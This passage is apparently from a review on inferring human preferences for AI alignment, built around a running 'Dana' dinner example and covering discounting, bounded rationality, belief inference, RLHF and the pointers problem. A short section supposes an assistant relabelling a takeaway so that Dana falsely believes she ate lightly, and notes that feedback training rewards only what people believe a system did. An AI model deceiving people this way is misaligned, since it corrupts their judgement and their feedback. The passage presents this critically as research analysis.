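Only a reversal, where Dana prefers takeaway in the evening but picks it less than 50 per cent of the time in the morning, points to something like hyperbolic discounting. An exponential discounter who preferred takeaway in the evening would also pick it less often in the morning, because discounting shrinks the difference between the dinners and the noise then counts for more. So would a steady Dana who was half asleep and had a lower β. Neither would drop below 50 per cent, but distinguishing 44 per cent from 50 would take nearly 300 mornings.

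A hyperbolic discounter may or may not foresee that her preferences will reverse. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership that costs 1 point to buy, exercise that costs 16 one step later, and benefits of 30 one step after that. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. At the gym door, it is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive agent expects to stick to her plan, so she buys the membership but never uses it. A sophisticated agent foresees this and stays at home. A resolute agent keeps to her original plan and exercises.

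Naive and sophisticated Danas order equally often in the evening, but they differ in how much they would pay in the morning for a lock on the delivery app. By the same arithmetic, the lock is worth 0.17 to a sophisticated Dana and 0.11 to a naive one, who wants some protection from her own noise but doesn't foresee the temptation. With β = 1, this difference is far too small to notice, though it would show up sooner in a less noisy person.

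Even an engineer who knows Dana's exact hyperbolic discount curve cannot generally recover what she would want without discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, for any reward, some other reward produces identical behaviour in such an agent but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting, unless the two kinds of discounting agree about the next step. Suppose takeaway is worth 4.13 to Dana at once, −6.73 after three hours and 5 after a hundred hours, perhaps because regular customers get a treat. She still orders 70 per cent of the time in the evening and 44 per cent in the morning, but without discounting, takeaway is now about 0.75 better than cooking. The late reward hardly affects her choices, yet it determines which option is better without discounting. Asking her at other times before the meal would help in principle, but fifty hours ahead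 the two accounts predict that she would choose takeaway 48.4 and 48.9 per cent of the time, which would be hard to tell apart.

Even if the engineer settled all of this and was sure of the original numbers, calling the undiscounted value Dana's real preference would be a further assumption, because none of her choices expresses it directly. If she acted on the undiscounted values, she would order on about 1 evening in 40, but when she is asked further and further ahead, her chance of ordering only approaches 1 in 2. The assumption is attractive because people do regret giving in to temptation and do pay for locks. But someone could equally well say that she cares about having pleasures soon, and count her impatience as part of her reward. Skalse and Abate concede that once preferences change with time, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

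### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

The engineer could also leave several of these planners open and let the data weigh them against each other. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people walking to lunch. Their agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(α·EU), where α plays the part of β and the expected utility of action a, at a delay of d steps, is

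EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ].

Here U is the undiscounted utility, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. A naive agent predicts a′ by continuing to count the delay from the present, as if its later self would share its present preferences. A sophisticated agent predicts a′ with the delay reset to zero, which is how it will actually choose when it reaches s′. The agent may also be wrong about the world, so it has probabilistic beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it observes the world.

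An agent is defined by its beliefs, utilities, type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), discount rate k and noise α. Evans and colleagues gave each of these a uniform prior over a limited range and computed how probable each combination was after a few observed walks.

The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each place gives an immediate utility and a delayed one, so donuts can be enjoyable now and disappointing later. In one episode, Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut store she passes just before arriving. If she knows the map and the two donut stores are identical, her route makes no sense as a plan to get donuts, because the other branch is closer to where she started. The program inferred that either her choices were extremely noisy or she was naive. If she was naive, she must have valued the café more than donuts,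 because she set out for it, but not much more, because she stopped at the donut store on the way. In another episode, Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut store, which suggests that she is a sophisticated agent avoiding temptation.

False beliefs could also explain these choices. Beth's longer route also passes the noodle shop. If the shop is closed and she may not have known that, perhaps she wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. The more strongly she believed it was open, the better a high utility for noodles explains her route. Similarly, Alice might not have known about the nearer donut store. Both cases are similar to that of Dana and the grocer, and inferring beliefs and rewards jointly has become a subject of its own.

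In the most striking case, the same person eats donuts in two episodes and, in a third, takes a longer route to eat at the café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she prefers donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

The walker is invented and has no true preferences to check the program's inferences against, so Evans and colleagues compared them with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker favour the café on two occasions rated explanations of the Alice and Beth episodes from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the walker gave in to temptation and that the walker avoided it. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing any earlier choices or being assured that the walker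 knew the map. The program and the people agreed on the three likeliest kinds of explanation for each walk. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation, which explains these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. In the third, 50 people saw the three mixed episodes, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café.

That last figure has a margin of 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split. It supports the modest claim that people do not simply count visits. Agreement with human judges shows only that the program's assumptions match people's, which is valuable if the engineer wants those assumptions. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard of evaluation as a priority for later work.

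### Limits on planning, thinking and attention

None of the rules so far accounts for the difficulty of planning. Suppose Dana buys rice and peppers on the way home, starts cooking, finds there are no onions and orders a takeaway. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational would treat the order as evidence that she prefers takeaway, but a friend would say that she wanted to cook and hadn't thought it through.

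Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a planner that can fail like this. The agent searches for a route to its goal, looking first, with some randomness, at the states that seem easiest to reach and closest to the goal. It stops searching at a randomly drawn limit and sets off towards the most promising state it has found. It plans again only when it reaches the end of its partial plan or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps several guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. It extends these plans as the agent moves and gives more weight to the guesses that match what the agent did.

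They tried this on a maze where keys open doors and the agent wants one of three gems. Sometimes the agent has to go back for a key it forgot. Sometimes it wastes a key on the wrong door and can never reach its gem. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such recordings and guessed the goal as they went. The program's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann-rational method. When the agent turned back for a key, the Boltzmann method kept rating the wrong gem as more likely, because it attributes all mistakes to noisy actions and so treated turning back as more noise. In recordings of five human players, the program ranked the right gem first 79 per cent of the time when three quarters of the recording had played. It needs a short list of possible goals, and it treats every goal as an end in itself, so it couldn't discover that Dana cooked to get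 an hour without screens.

A more general idea, resource rationality, assumes that people choose the way of thinking that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for the time and effort it takes. This explains many known biases as reasonable shortcuts. Its weakness is that the modeller must set the penalty, and a modeller who can set it freely could make almost any behaviour look sensible.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, works with a version that has an exact formula. A person comparing two options maximises her expected payoff minus κ times the information she takes in. Her choices then follow

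log(P(order)/P(cook)) = α + (1/κ)(u(order) − u(cook)),

where α is a habitual leaning towards one option. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with β = 1/κ. It gives β a meaning, the ease of telling the options apart, and so a reason to vary from one comparison to the next. That is awkward for the engineer, because choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in value. Dana's 0.85 could be a difference of 0.85 at β = 1 or of 8.5 at β = 0.1, so a near-even split might mean that two dinners are equally good or that an important difference is hard to see.

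Fitting a single β to such data can rank options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People can easily tell B from C but find it much harder to compare either with A. A majority picks the better option in every pair, yet the fitted scores put B above A, because with a single β, the large majority for B over C implies a large difference in value.

More choices of the same kind won't solve this, but timing them may help. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people said which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, with people taking an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. This is a small amount of information, and it comes from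 judgements about bars rather than dinners, but many apps could record response times with almost no effort.

People also leave things out of the picture altogether. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture C, containing only some of the objects on the road. The worth of a picture is the reward that the driver would really earn by planning with it, minus one point for each object in it. The driver picks a picture with probability proportional to

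exp( V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C) ),

where V(s, π_C) is that reward, |C| is the number of objects and H is a bias towards noticing certain things. A driver from southern California might have a bias towards ignoring ice. In their simulated road, ice makes the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. A driver with a moderate bias crosses the first patch but avoids the second, which has parked cars nearby, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both.

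To an observer who assumes full attention, such a driver seems to like ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting a bonus for driving on ice, along with the driver's noise and discount rate. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly used one of two ice patches that the original had used about equally. So even a reward invented to explain a mistake cannot always reproduce it, at least when the reward is this kind of bonus. In a more realistic simulator, with scenes recorded on real roads, twelve minutes of driving were enough to estimate three attentional biases. But the drivers were simulated, and the method assumed their rewards were known. The engineer knows neither the rewards nor the biases. If Dana never thinks about heartburn when she opens the app, her choices may look the same as if she had thought about it and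 discounted it.

### Varying the rationality parameter by answer

Developers who train chatbots on people's choices between two answers usually apply the Boltzmann rule with one β for everybody and every question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each choice its own β, so that choices likely to reflect a cognitive bias count for less. A language model reads the question and the chosen answer and estimates the probability D that the choice was biased. The parameter is then

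β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. On their larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so β drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5. In practice this is close to sorting the choices into those to keep and those to ignore.

Their questions came from collections designed to provoke known errors, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They simulated human judges who made three biased choices for every correct one. A small language model answered 42.4 per cent of the test questions correctly before this training, but only about 1.7 per cent after training with a fixed β, whatever its value. This makes sense because a single β only rescales all the learned scores together, so the biased majority still determines which answers score highest. When β varied by answer, the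 model got 67.6 per cent right.

Most importantly, D depends on the answer chosen as well as on the question. On a smaller dataset, a version based only on whether the question invited bias scored 9.4 per cent, against 54.6 for one based on the response. When a person resists the bias, their answer is unusually good evidence, which is lost if every question that invites bias is discounted.

The method depends on how well the language model judges which choices are biased. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised with more than 85 per cent accuracy, training improved the results by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where it was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. The biased choices were also simulated, and each question had a correct answer for the judge to recognise, whereas Dana's choice of dinner has none. A judge that marked her evening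 orders as biased and her morning plans as sound would be making the normative assumption on the engineer's behalf. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism and answer that they override people only where psychologists have long documented less rational choices. This is a good defence for correcting mistakes in arithmetic and probability, but it is much weaker for choices like Dana's takeaway orders.

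### Matching the rule to the task

The Boltzmann rule is a sensible default when people are practised, the options are distinct and the consequences arrive together, as in choosing a road. It takes little computation, and its assumption that errors are random does little harm in these cases. In other cases, the engineer should choose a model that accounts for the mistakes people are likely to make. If costs and benefits arrive at different times, as they do with food, exercise and money, she needs a model of discounting. For tasks with many steps and dead ends, she needs a model of planning in which people may give up before finding a good plan, and for crowded scenes she needs a model of attention. If many of the options are nearly identical, she should at least correct for their similarity.

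She can test some of this. She can give people a task with a known reward, such as points for reaching a goal, and see which rule predicts their behaviour. If a rule fails there, she has little reason to use it elsewhere. She can also collect data on which the rival rules disagree, such as choices made at several distances, offers of a lock, false starts and response times. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that when people make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, greater uncertainty makes it easier to learn how they trade one type of error against another, even if they are not optimal decision-makers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for richer models of limited rationality. Some researchers try to learn the planner from data instead of choosing it from a list.

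If the rules still leave several models tied, the engineer can keep them all and look for an action that does well under each. For example, the assistant could ask Dana every morning to fix the evening's dinner. A steady Dana would lose nothing, since she would choose takeaway as often as before. A tempted Dana would have takeaway on 44 evenings in a hundred instead of 70. Asking in the morning still relies on a normative assumption, because it favours the morning's choice over the evening's, but Dana can see this assumption and can refuse to answer.

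## Modelling what the person believes and what their concepts refer to

In most of the planners so far, Dana has correct beliefs about the world, and the planners differ in how she acts on them. In the explanation about the grocer, she decides sensibly but from a false belief.

Suppose takeaway is worth 1 to her. Setting out to cook is worth 2 if the grocer is open and 0 if it is shut, since she then gets a wasted walk and no dinner. If she gives "open" a probability of 0.075, she expects

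takeaway = 1,  cooking = 0.075 × 2 + 0.925 × 0 = 0.15.

The difference is 0.85 again. With β = 1, this mistaken Dana orders takeaway on 70 per cent of evenings, just like the steady Dana and the tempted Dana. But she would rather cook. Once she knows that the grocer is open, cooking is worth 1 more than takeaway, and she orders on only 27 per cent of evenings.

### How belief and desire trade off

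Let q be the probability Dana assigns to "open" and c the value she puts on a cooked meal. Her receipts show that 1 − qc = 0.85, so qc = 0.15. They don't determine q and c separately, because a higher q with a lower c can give the same product.

| Probability she gives to "open" (q) | Value of a cooked meal (c) | Orders per 100 evenings once she knows it is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 67 |
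| 0.15 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.075 | 2 | 27 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 2 |

All five rows fit the receipts equally well. Dana prefers takeaway if q is above 0.15 and cooking if it is below. The receipts also can't show whether her belief is false. If the grocer is shut on 37 evenings in 40, her belief is true, and she needs another grocer rather than a note of the opening hours.

Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the grocer is in fact open on 9 evenings in 10, an economist would set q at 0.9 and infer that a cooked meal is worth about 0.17 to Dana, when it is really worth 2. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. They point out that "model-free" methods, which learn from records of what followed each action without modelling the person's beliefs, still rely on it implicitly. The assumption matters a lot because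 8 of the 11 unknowns in their two-state example are beliefs about what each action leads to.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Instead of assuming that Dana's beliefs are correct, the engineer can treat them as one more unknown:

P(R, b | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, b) P(R) P(b),

where b stands for her beliefs. Evans and colleagues did this for people walking to lunch. Psychologists use similar models to explain how people read one another. Rawat and Rust describe work by Baker and colleagues in which an observer treats the person she is watching as a planner who may be acting on false beliefs.

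The formula doesn't remove the trade-off, because every row of the table makes Dana's choices equally likely. More receipts therefore won't move the engineer from her prior. If she thinks people generally know their grocer's hours, she will conclude that Dana likes takeaway. She needs evidence that depends differently on Dana's belief and Dana's desire.

The assistant can distinguish a steady Dana from a mistaken one by changing the environment. If it fills the fridge, the grocer no longer matters. A steady Dana would still order on 70 per cent of evenings, while a mistaken Dana would drop to 27 per cent, so a dozen evenings would usually be enough to tell which she is.

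The engineer can also ask Dana whether the grocer is open in the evening. To get a number, the engineer can offer her two ways to win the same prize. Dana wins the first way if the grocer turns out to be open, and the second way with a stated probability x. She should switch from the first to the second as x rises past q, however much she cares about the prize. This still assumes that she picks the better odds, so measuring her belief this way relies on an assumption about the planner.

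When the reward is already known, choices can reveal beliefs directly. Rawat and Rust cite *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), which analysed whether professional tennis players served to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. It is reasonable to assume that the server wants to win the game. The beliefs that matter are about the chance that each kind of serve lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. The researchers estimated these chances first from the results of the serves alone, and then from the results and the choices together, assuming that each server picked nearly the best direction given what he believed. They took any gap between the two estimates as a sign of false belief.

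The gaps were large. Anderson and colleagues estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing serve directions better, provided that Djokovic did not adapt. Tennis scoring magnifies small errors, since a server who wins 55 per cent of points, rather than 50, wins about 62 per cent of games. The servers' choices were close to the best available given their estimated beliefs, so Anderson and colleagues attribute the errors more to mistaken beliefs than to an inability to optimise.

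Their estimates of belief depend heavily on how far ahead they assume a server plans. If Nadal plans for the whole game when serving to Roger Federer, his choices make sense only if he holds pessimistic beliefs, which imply that he would win 64 per cent of those games. He actually won 79 per cent. If he plans only for the current point, the inferred beliefs imply 81 per cent. Among ten pairings of top players, planning for the whole game fit best in one, planning for the point in four and planning for the single serve in three. In the other two, a statistical summary with no planning fit better than all three models. So even when the reward is not in dispute, a wrong assumption about planning can look like a false belief.

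### Questions that keep beliefs out of the answer

No score shows what Dana values, but the engineer can ask her questions whose answers depend little on what she believes about the grocer's hours. The engineer can describe two complete evenings and ask which Dana prefers, rather than asking whether she wants to cook or order. In one evening, Dana walks to the grocer, finds it open and cooks. In the other, she orders. Dana may think the first evening unlikely but can still say she would prefer it. With β = 1, she picks it 73 per cent of the time.

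Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, develop this idea for people who compare short stretches of behaviour, such as two video clips of a robot. In their model, a person scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it and then adding her own estimate of what will follow:

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V̂(s_T).

Here s_T is the clip's final state and V̂ is the value she expects from there on. They call this sum the bootstrapped return. They prove that a learner who uses this model can recover a suitable reward even if the person's beliefs about the world are wrong.

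An ambiguity from the economists' problem helps to explain the result. The clip shows what each action led to, so the person only has to guess what happens after it ends, and false beliefs can enter only through V̂. A learner may mistake part of V̂ for reward, but at each step in the clip that part has the form h(s′) − h(s). These terms cancel, as the fees and advance payments did in the economists' problem, so the best policy stays the same even in a world where the person's beliefs are false.

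The rival model, in which people judge actions by their regret, lacks this protection. It scores the decision to visit the grocer by where the person expects it to lead, so the score depends on their belief about the grocer, and the learner can recover the reward only if that belief is correct. The bootstrapped return therefore has an advantage only if people actually judge clips by it. Dana might not, if she finds an open grocer so implausible that she ignores that part of the description.

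### Beliefs about the machine

What happens after a clip also depends on who is acting. Dana might turn down an offer to cook for her because she expects the assistant to burn the rice. An engineer who ignored this would again conclude that she likes takeaway.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study beliefs of this kind in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. If the people comparing the two routes overrate the car's driving, their answers will teach it to take the cliff road, where it may fall off.

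In their model, the probability that someone prefers a clip is proportional to

exp( α Σ γᵗ A_belief(s_t, a_t) ),

where α sets how consistent her answers are and γ is the discount factor. A_belief is the advantage of an action: how much better it is than what she imagines the machine would normally do in that state, given how she expects it to carry on afterwards. The standard regret model is the special case in which she imagines a perfect machine.

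Dandekar and colleagues define a person's ideal belief as the one that would lead her to give the answers that train the best policy attainable from the available comparisons. They prove that if her estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The error can change what the machine does in only one state, and each visit to that state reduces the policy's value by at most δ, before discounting. In the worst case, the machine is in that state at every step and loses δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) in total. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10δ.

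The theorem assumes single-step clips, perfectly consistent answers and a machine that stores a separate action for every state. It also assumes that the ideal belief accurately forecasts how well the machine will do. Ranking the actions correctly would not be enough, because an error much smaller than the real stakes could then reverse the ranking. The researchers extend the bound to inconsistent answers but leave open the case of neural networks, where an error about one state can change behaviour in others.

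They also ran a simulation in which an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and made a random move some fraction of the time. When it made no random moves, simulated judges who knew this trained it to an average score of 7.92, while judges who thought half its moves were random got it to only 3.47. When half its moves were random, accurate judges got it to −7.36, and judges who thought it made no random moves got it to −8.45. But when one move in ten was random, judges who thought it made no random moves got it to 3.11, while accurate judges got it to only 1.47.

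To see whether real people's answers depend on such beliefs, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. With 46 people in each group after exclusions, those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

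The study is reasonable evidence that what people have just seen a machine do affects how they judge it. It is weaker evidence about why, because a crash may simply remind people that roads are dangerous. Participants' written comments on the car's skills did become more negative after the crash video, which supports the researchers' explanation. The researchers recommend showing people representative samples of what the machine currently does, and warn that a selection that hid its failures would be manipulation.

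### Forgetting

If Dana is mistaken, she should soon find out, because she sets out to cook on three evenings in ten and will see whether the grocer is open. Her ordering should then fall from 70 per cent to 27 per cent. If it never falls, the engineer should doubt that a false belief is the cause, unless Dana forgets each time she finds the grocer open or treats it as an exception.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who forget. Their agent reasons correctly, but from a history that its memory has altered. At each step it recomputes its belief from everything it now seems to remember, rather than updating its previous belief with the new observation, because a memory that was accurate before may have faded since. It then takes the action that looks best given that belief.

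An observer who wants to infer the agent's memory has to consider every history it might remember, and the number of these grows very quickly with time. Zhu and colleagues instead have the observer track a limited number of guesses about how fast the agent's memory fades, each with its own set of guesses about what the agent now remembers. After each action, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that made the action likely. They tested the method on a simulated T-shaped maze, in which the agent sees an object at the start and must later walk to the arm that matches it. Fewer than 100 observed steps were enough to estimate how forgetful the agent was. An assistant could then decide whether to give a small reminder or tell the agent directly where to go.

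The agents were all simulated, and the observer already knew the maze, the goal and the form their forgetting took. For Dana, the goal is the main unknown. Under the model, though, a forgetful Dana would order less often after a successful trip to the grocer and then drift back towards 70 per cent. A steady Dana wouldn't change, since she knew the opening hours all along, and neither would a tempted Dana. A message at five o'clock saying that the grocer is open would test whether Dana forgets, and would help her if she does.

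### The pointers problem

Dana's mistake about the grocer is easy to correct because she and the assistant mean the same thing by "open". They may not share a meaning for some of the other things she cares about. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described this difficulty in 2020 and called it the pointers problem.

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers and never observes directly, such as another person's happiness. Wentworth argues that people's preferences are mostly about latent variables in their own models of the world. Dana may care whether her sister is happy, or whether a forest she will never visit is still standing. She doesn't observe either of these, and neither is a statement about atoms. If O is what she has observed and X stands for the latent variables in her model, she chooses the action a that maximises

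E_Dana[ u(X) | O, a ],

where u is her utility function and the average uses the probabilities in her model. The assistant has a different and probably better model, with latent variables X′. The pointers problem is to find which function of X′, if any, corresponds to X. Without one, the assistant can't apply u to anything in its own model. A complete and correct copy of u would not help, because u takes inputs that may exist only in Dana's model.

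Suppose Dana thinks of dinners as more or less heavy. In her model, a heavy meal leaves a residue in the body that causes heartburn, bad sleep and sluggish mornings. She scores each dinner as its pleasure minus its heaviness. The takeaway gives her 4 points of pleasure and has a heaviness of 3, so it scores 1. Home cooking gives her 2 points of pleasure and has no heaviness, so it scores 2.

The assistant knows some physiology. Its model has separate variables for fat, acidity, portion size and the time Dana eats, but none for residue. In her usual dinners these variables rise and fall together, so heaviness could refer to any of them. Then a café opens nearby and sells a chilli and tomato soup that gives her 3 points of pleasure. The soup has hardly any fat, but it keeps her awake with heartburn. It scores 3 and is the best dinner available if heaviness means fat, but it scores 3 − 3 = 0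 and is the worst if heaviness means whatever keeps her awake.

A strictly literal translation would be even worse. No such residue exists, so every dinner would have a heaviness of 0, and the assistant would order the takeaway every night for its 4 points of pleasure. Dana would reasonably object that she still wants to avoid heartburn, even if she is wrong about its cause.

### Caring about the world and caring about one's estimate of it

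If the assistant tries to avoid translating anything by aiming for dinners that Dana will judge to be light, it could meet that aim by changing the label on the takeaway. Dana would believe that she had eaten a light meal, and her estimate of the evening's utility would be high.

Dana wouldn't agree to this plan if someone described it to her in advance. In her present model, a false label leaves the dinner as heavy as before, so the plan scores 1 and cooking scores 2. She bases her choices on her estimates because they are all she has, but her utility function applies to the dinner's actual heaviness. Likewise, someone who wants her sister to be happy would not accept a pill that merely convinced her that her sister was happy. Feedback-based training can have the same problem, since people can reward only what they believe a system has done.

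The obvious fix is to predict what each plan would actually lead to and score the result with Dana's present utility function. The assistant must then choose which model to predict with. Dana's model includes heaviness but also her false belief that the grocer is shut. The assistant's model has the correct opening hours but lacks heaviness. To correct Dana's beliefs while keeping her values, the assistant needs a way to translate between the two models.

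### Natural abstractions

Wentworth hopes that many translations already exist, because different minds tend to form the same concepts. Someone planning a picnic under a tree needs only a few facts about it, such as where it stands and how much shade it gives, and can ignore nearly everything about its atoms. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world makes certain summaries of this kind natural, and most systems that learn to predict the world will arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, a capable machine would have a concept of trees, and the engineer's remaining task would be to find it.

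Suppose Dana can tell whether the grocer is open from the lights in the window alone or from its recorded phone message alone. Suppose also that a variable M in the assistant's model fully explains why these clues agree, so that anyone who knows M learns nothing more about one clue from the other. Then M must determine whether the grocer is open. Otherwise, the grocer could still be either open or shut given M, the clues would still vary together, and M would not fully explain why they agree. Wentworth and David Lorell proved an approximate version of this result in 2025 for two models that make the same predictions about the clues.

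That last condition is demanding, since Dana and the assistant disagree about many things. Heaviness shows another weakness. On Dana's old menu it passes the test, because she could tell that a dinner was heavy from its fat alone or from the bad night alone. With the soup, those two clues no longer go together. The guarantee therefore covers only situations where they do, and an assistant that finds new ways to please her will tend to leave those situations. The hypothesis is most plausible for trees and shops, which leave many independent traces. It is less plausible for ideas such as a proper dinner or a fair share of the housework, on which people with the same facts disagree. Even if the right concept exists in both models, someone still has to identify which state of a brain or a network represents it.

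### Extending concepts to new cases

Armstrong expects concepts to become ambiguous in situations unlike the ones that formed them, and he calls the task of carrying them into such situations concept extrapolation. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows what can go wrong without it. They trained a program on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end had been the same goal throughout training, so nothing had prompted the program to distinguish them.

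In Armstrong's approach, the machine should keep several extensions of a concept that all fit the old cases and detect when they differ on a new one. It can then act cautiously or ask. Dana's assistant would keep both readings of heaviness, which differ on the soup. If it finds them equally likely, the soup is worth 1.5 points on average, less than the 2 points she gets from home cooking under either reading, so it should keep helping her cook until it has asked her. It should serve the soup without asking only if it is more than two-thirds sure that heaviness means fat.

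This is sensible advice for a household assistant, but there is no limit to the possible extensions. Heaviness could also mean fat on weekdays and acidity at weekends, which fits the old menu just as well. The assistant needs a rule for ignoring readings like that, and it can't get one from the past cases. Preferring simple readings helps only if the reading that is simple in the assistant's model is also the one Dana meant. Asking her works for soup, because she can imagine the bad night. If the assistant proposed a drink that removed all hunger for a week, she might have no view on whether it counted as a light dinner until someone asked, and her answer might then depend on how the question was worded.

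### Who decides on the translation?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, pointed out in response to Wentworth that the right translation itself depends on what the person would want, which applies to both proposals. Suppose the assistant explains the physiology to Dana. Whether the soup is heavy still depends on what she cares about, and a better theory of digestion can't determine that. She might say that she only ever cared about sleeping well, which would make the soup heavy. Or she might say that she wants to avoid the illnesses her father had, and then fat would matter more.

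The point matters most when a concept matches nothing. A woman might tend a shrine so that her grandmother's ghost will be at peace. If the assistant's model contains no ghosts, no state of the world in that model gives her what she asked for. If she stopped believing in ghosts, she might abandon the shrine, or she might want it kept up in her grandmother's memory. Which of these counts as respecting her original wish depends on her values.

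Translation therefore requires a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how much they should count. The engineer has to infer that too, so she can't treat translation as a technical step to complete before she starts inferring preferences. The explanation may also change the person. Dana could give one answer if she hears about sleep first and another if she hears about her father's illnesses first, and the assistant would have to interpret the words of either answer. The engineer can use a rough translation to ask a question, then use the answer to improve the translation, much as people do when they find that they have been using a word differently. But two reasonable starting points may lead to different results.

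## Learning biases from data, and the cost of a wrong model

Dana may fit none of the planners described so far. She may give in to food but never to shopping, or forget the grocer's hours only when she is tired. An engineer who writes out each quirk by hand will miss some. Machine-learning researchers often suggest training a neural network on enough of a person's behaviour to learn how that person plans.

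### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases from data. Their planner is a neural network that takes an environment and a reward and returns a policy. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network in small steps to reduce the mismatch between this policy and the demonstrator's. This requires the planner to be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly as those numbers change. The same procedure can then adjust a guess at the reward.

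If training could adjust the planner and the reward freely, the impossibility theorem would apply, because the network could learn to ignore or reverse the reward. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way across many tasks. This still allows a solution that reverses her preferences in every task, so they add one of two further assumptions.

The first is that the rewards are known for some of the tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the researchers then hold the planner fixed while they infer the rewards for the rest. The engineer could have Dana play a game for points, with small prizes now and larger ones later, and use her choices to learn how impatient she is.

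The alternative is to assume that the person is close to optimal. The researchers first train the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks, then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. This starting point favours explanations that need only small departures from perfect planning.

The demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers knew their true rewards. Some were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and some misjudged how reliably their actions would work. Learning the planner could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one lost far more accuracy than this gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need something between pure learning from data and built-in knowledge of human biases. Networks have improved a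 lot since 2019, so the loss may be smaller now, but learning the planner would still require one of the two assumptions.

Both assumptions can fail for Dana. The game helps only if she plays for the points, rather than to pass the time on a train, and only if she is as impatient about points as she is about food. The other assumption, that people are nearly optimal, is worse for her. A network that starts as a perfect planner needs only a little noise to explain her choices if she likes takeaway, but a large change if she is giving in to temptation on most evenings, so it will tend to infer that she likes takeaway. Assuming near-optimality works when people's mistakes are small or rare, but if ordering takeaway is a mistake, Dana makes it on most evenings.

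### Predicting choices without explaining them

Much larger networks can now predict human choices in a wide range of tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues made a model called Centaur by further training a 70-billion-parameter language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure.

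Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with misleading ones, Centaur often kept predicting people's original choices, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the transcripts. Dana's kitchen is not much like a psychology experiment, so a predictor that relies on such patterns may fail there.

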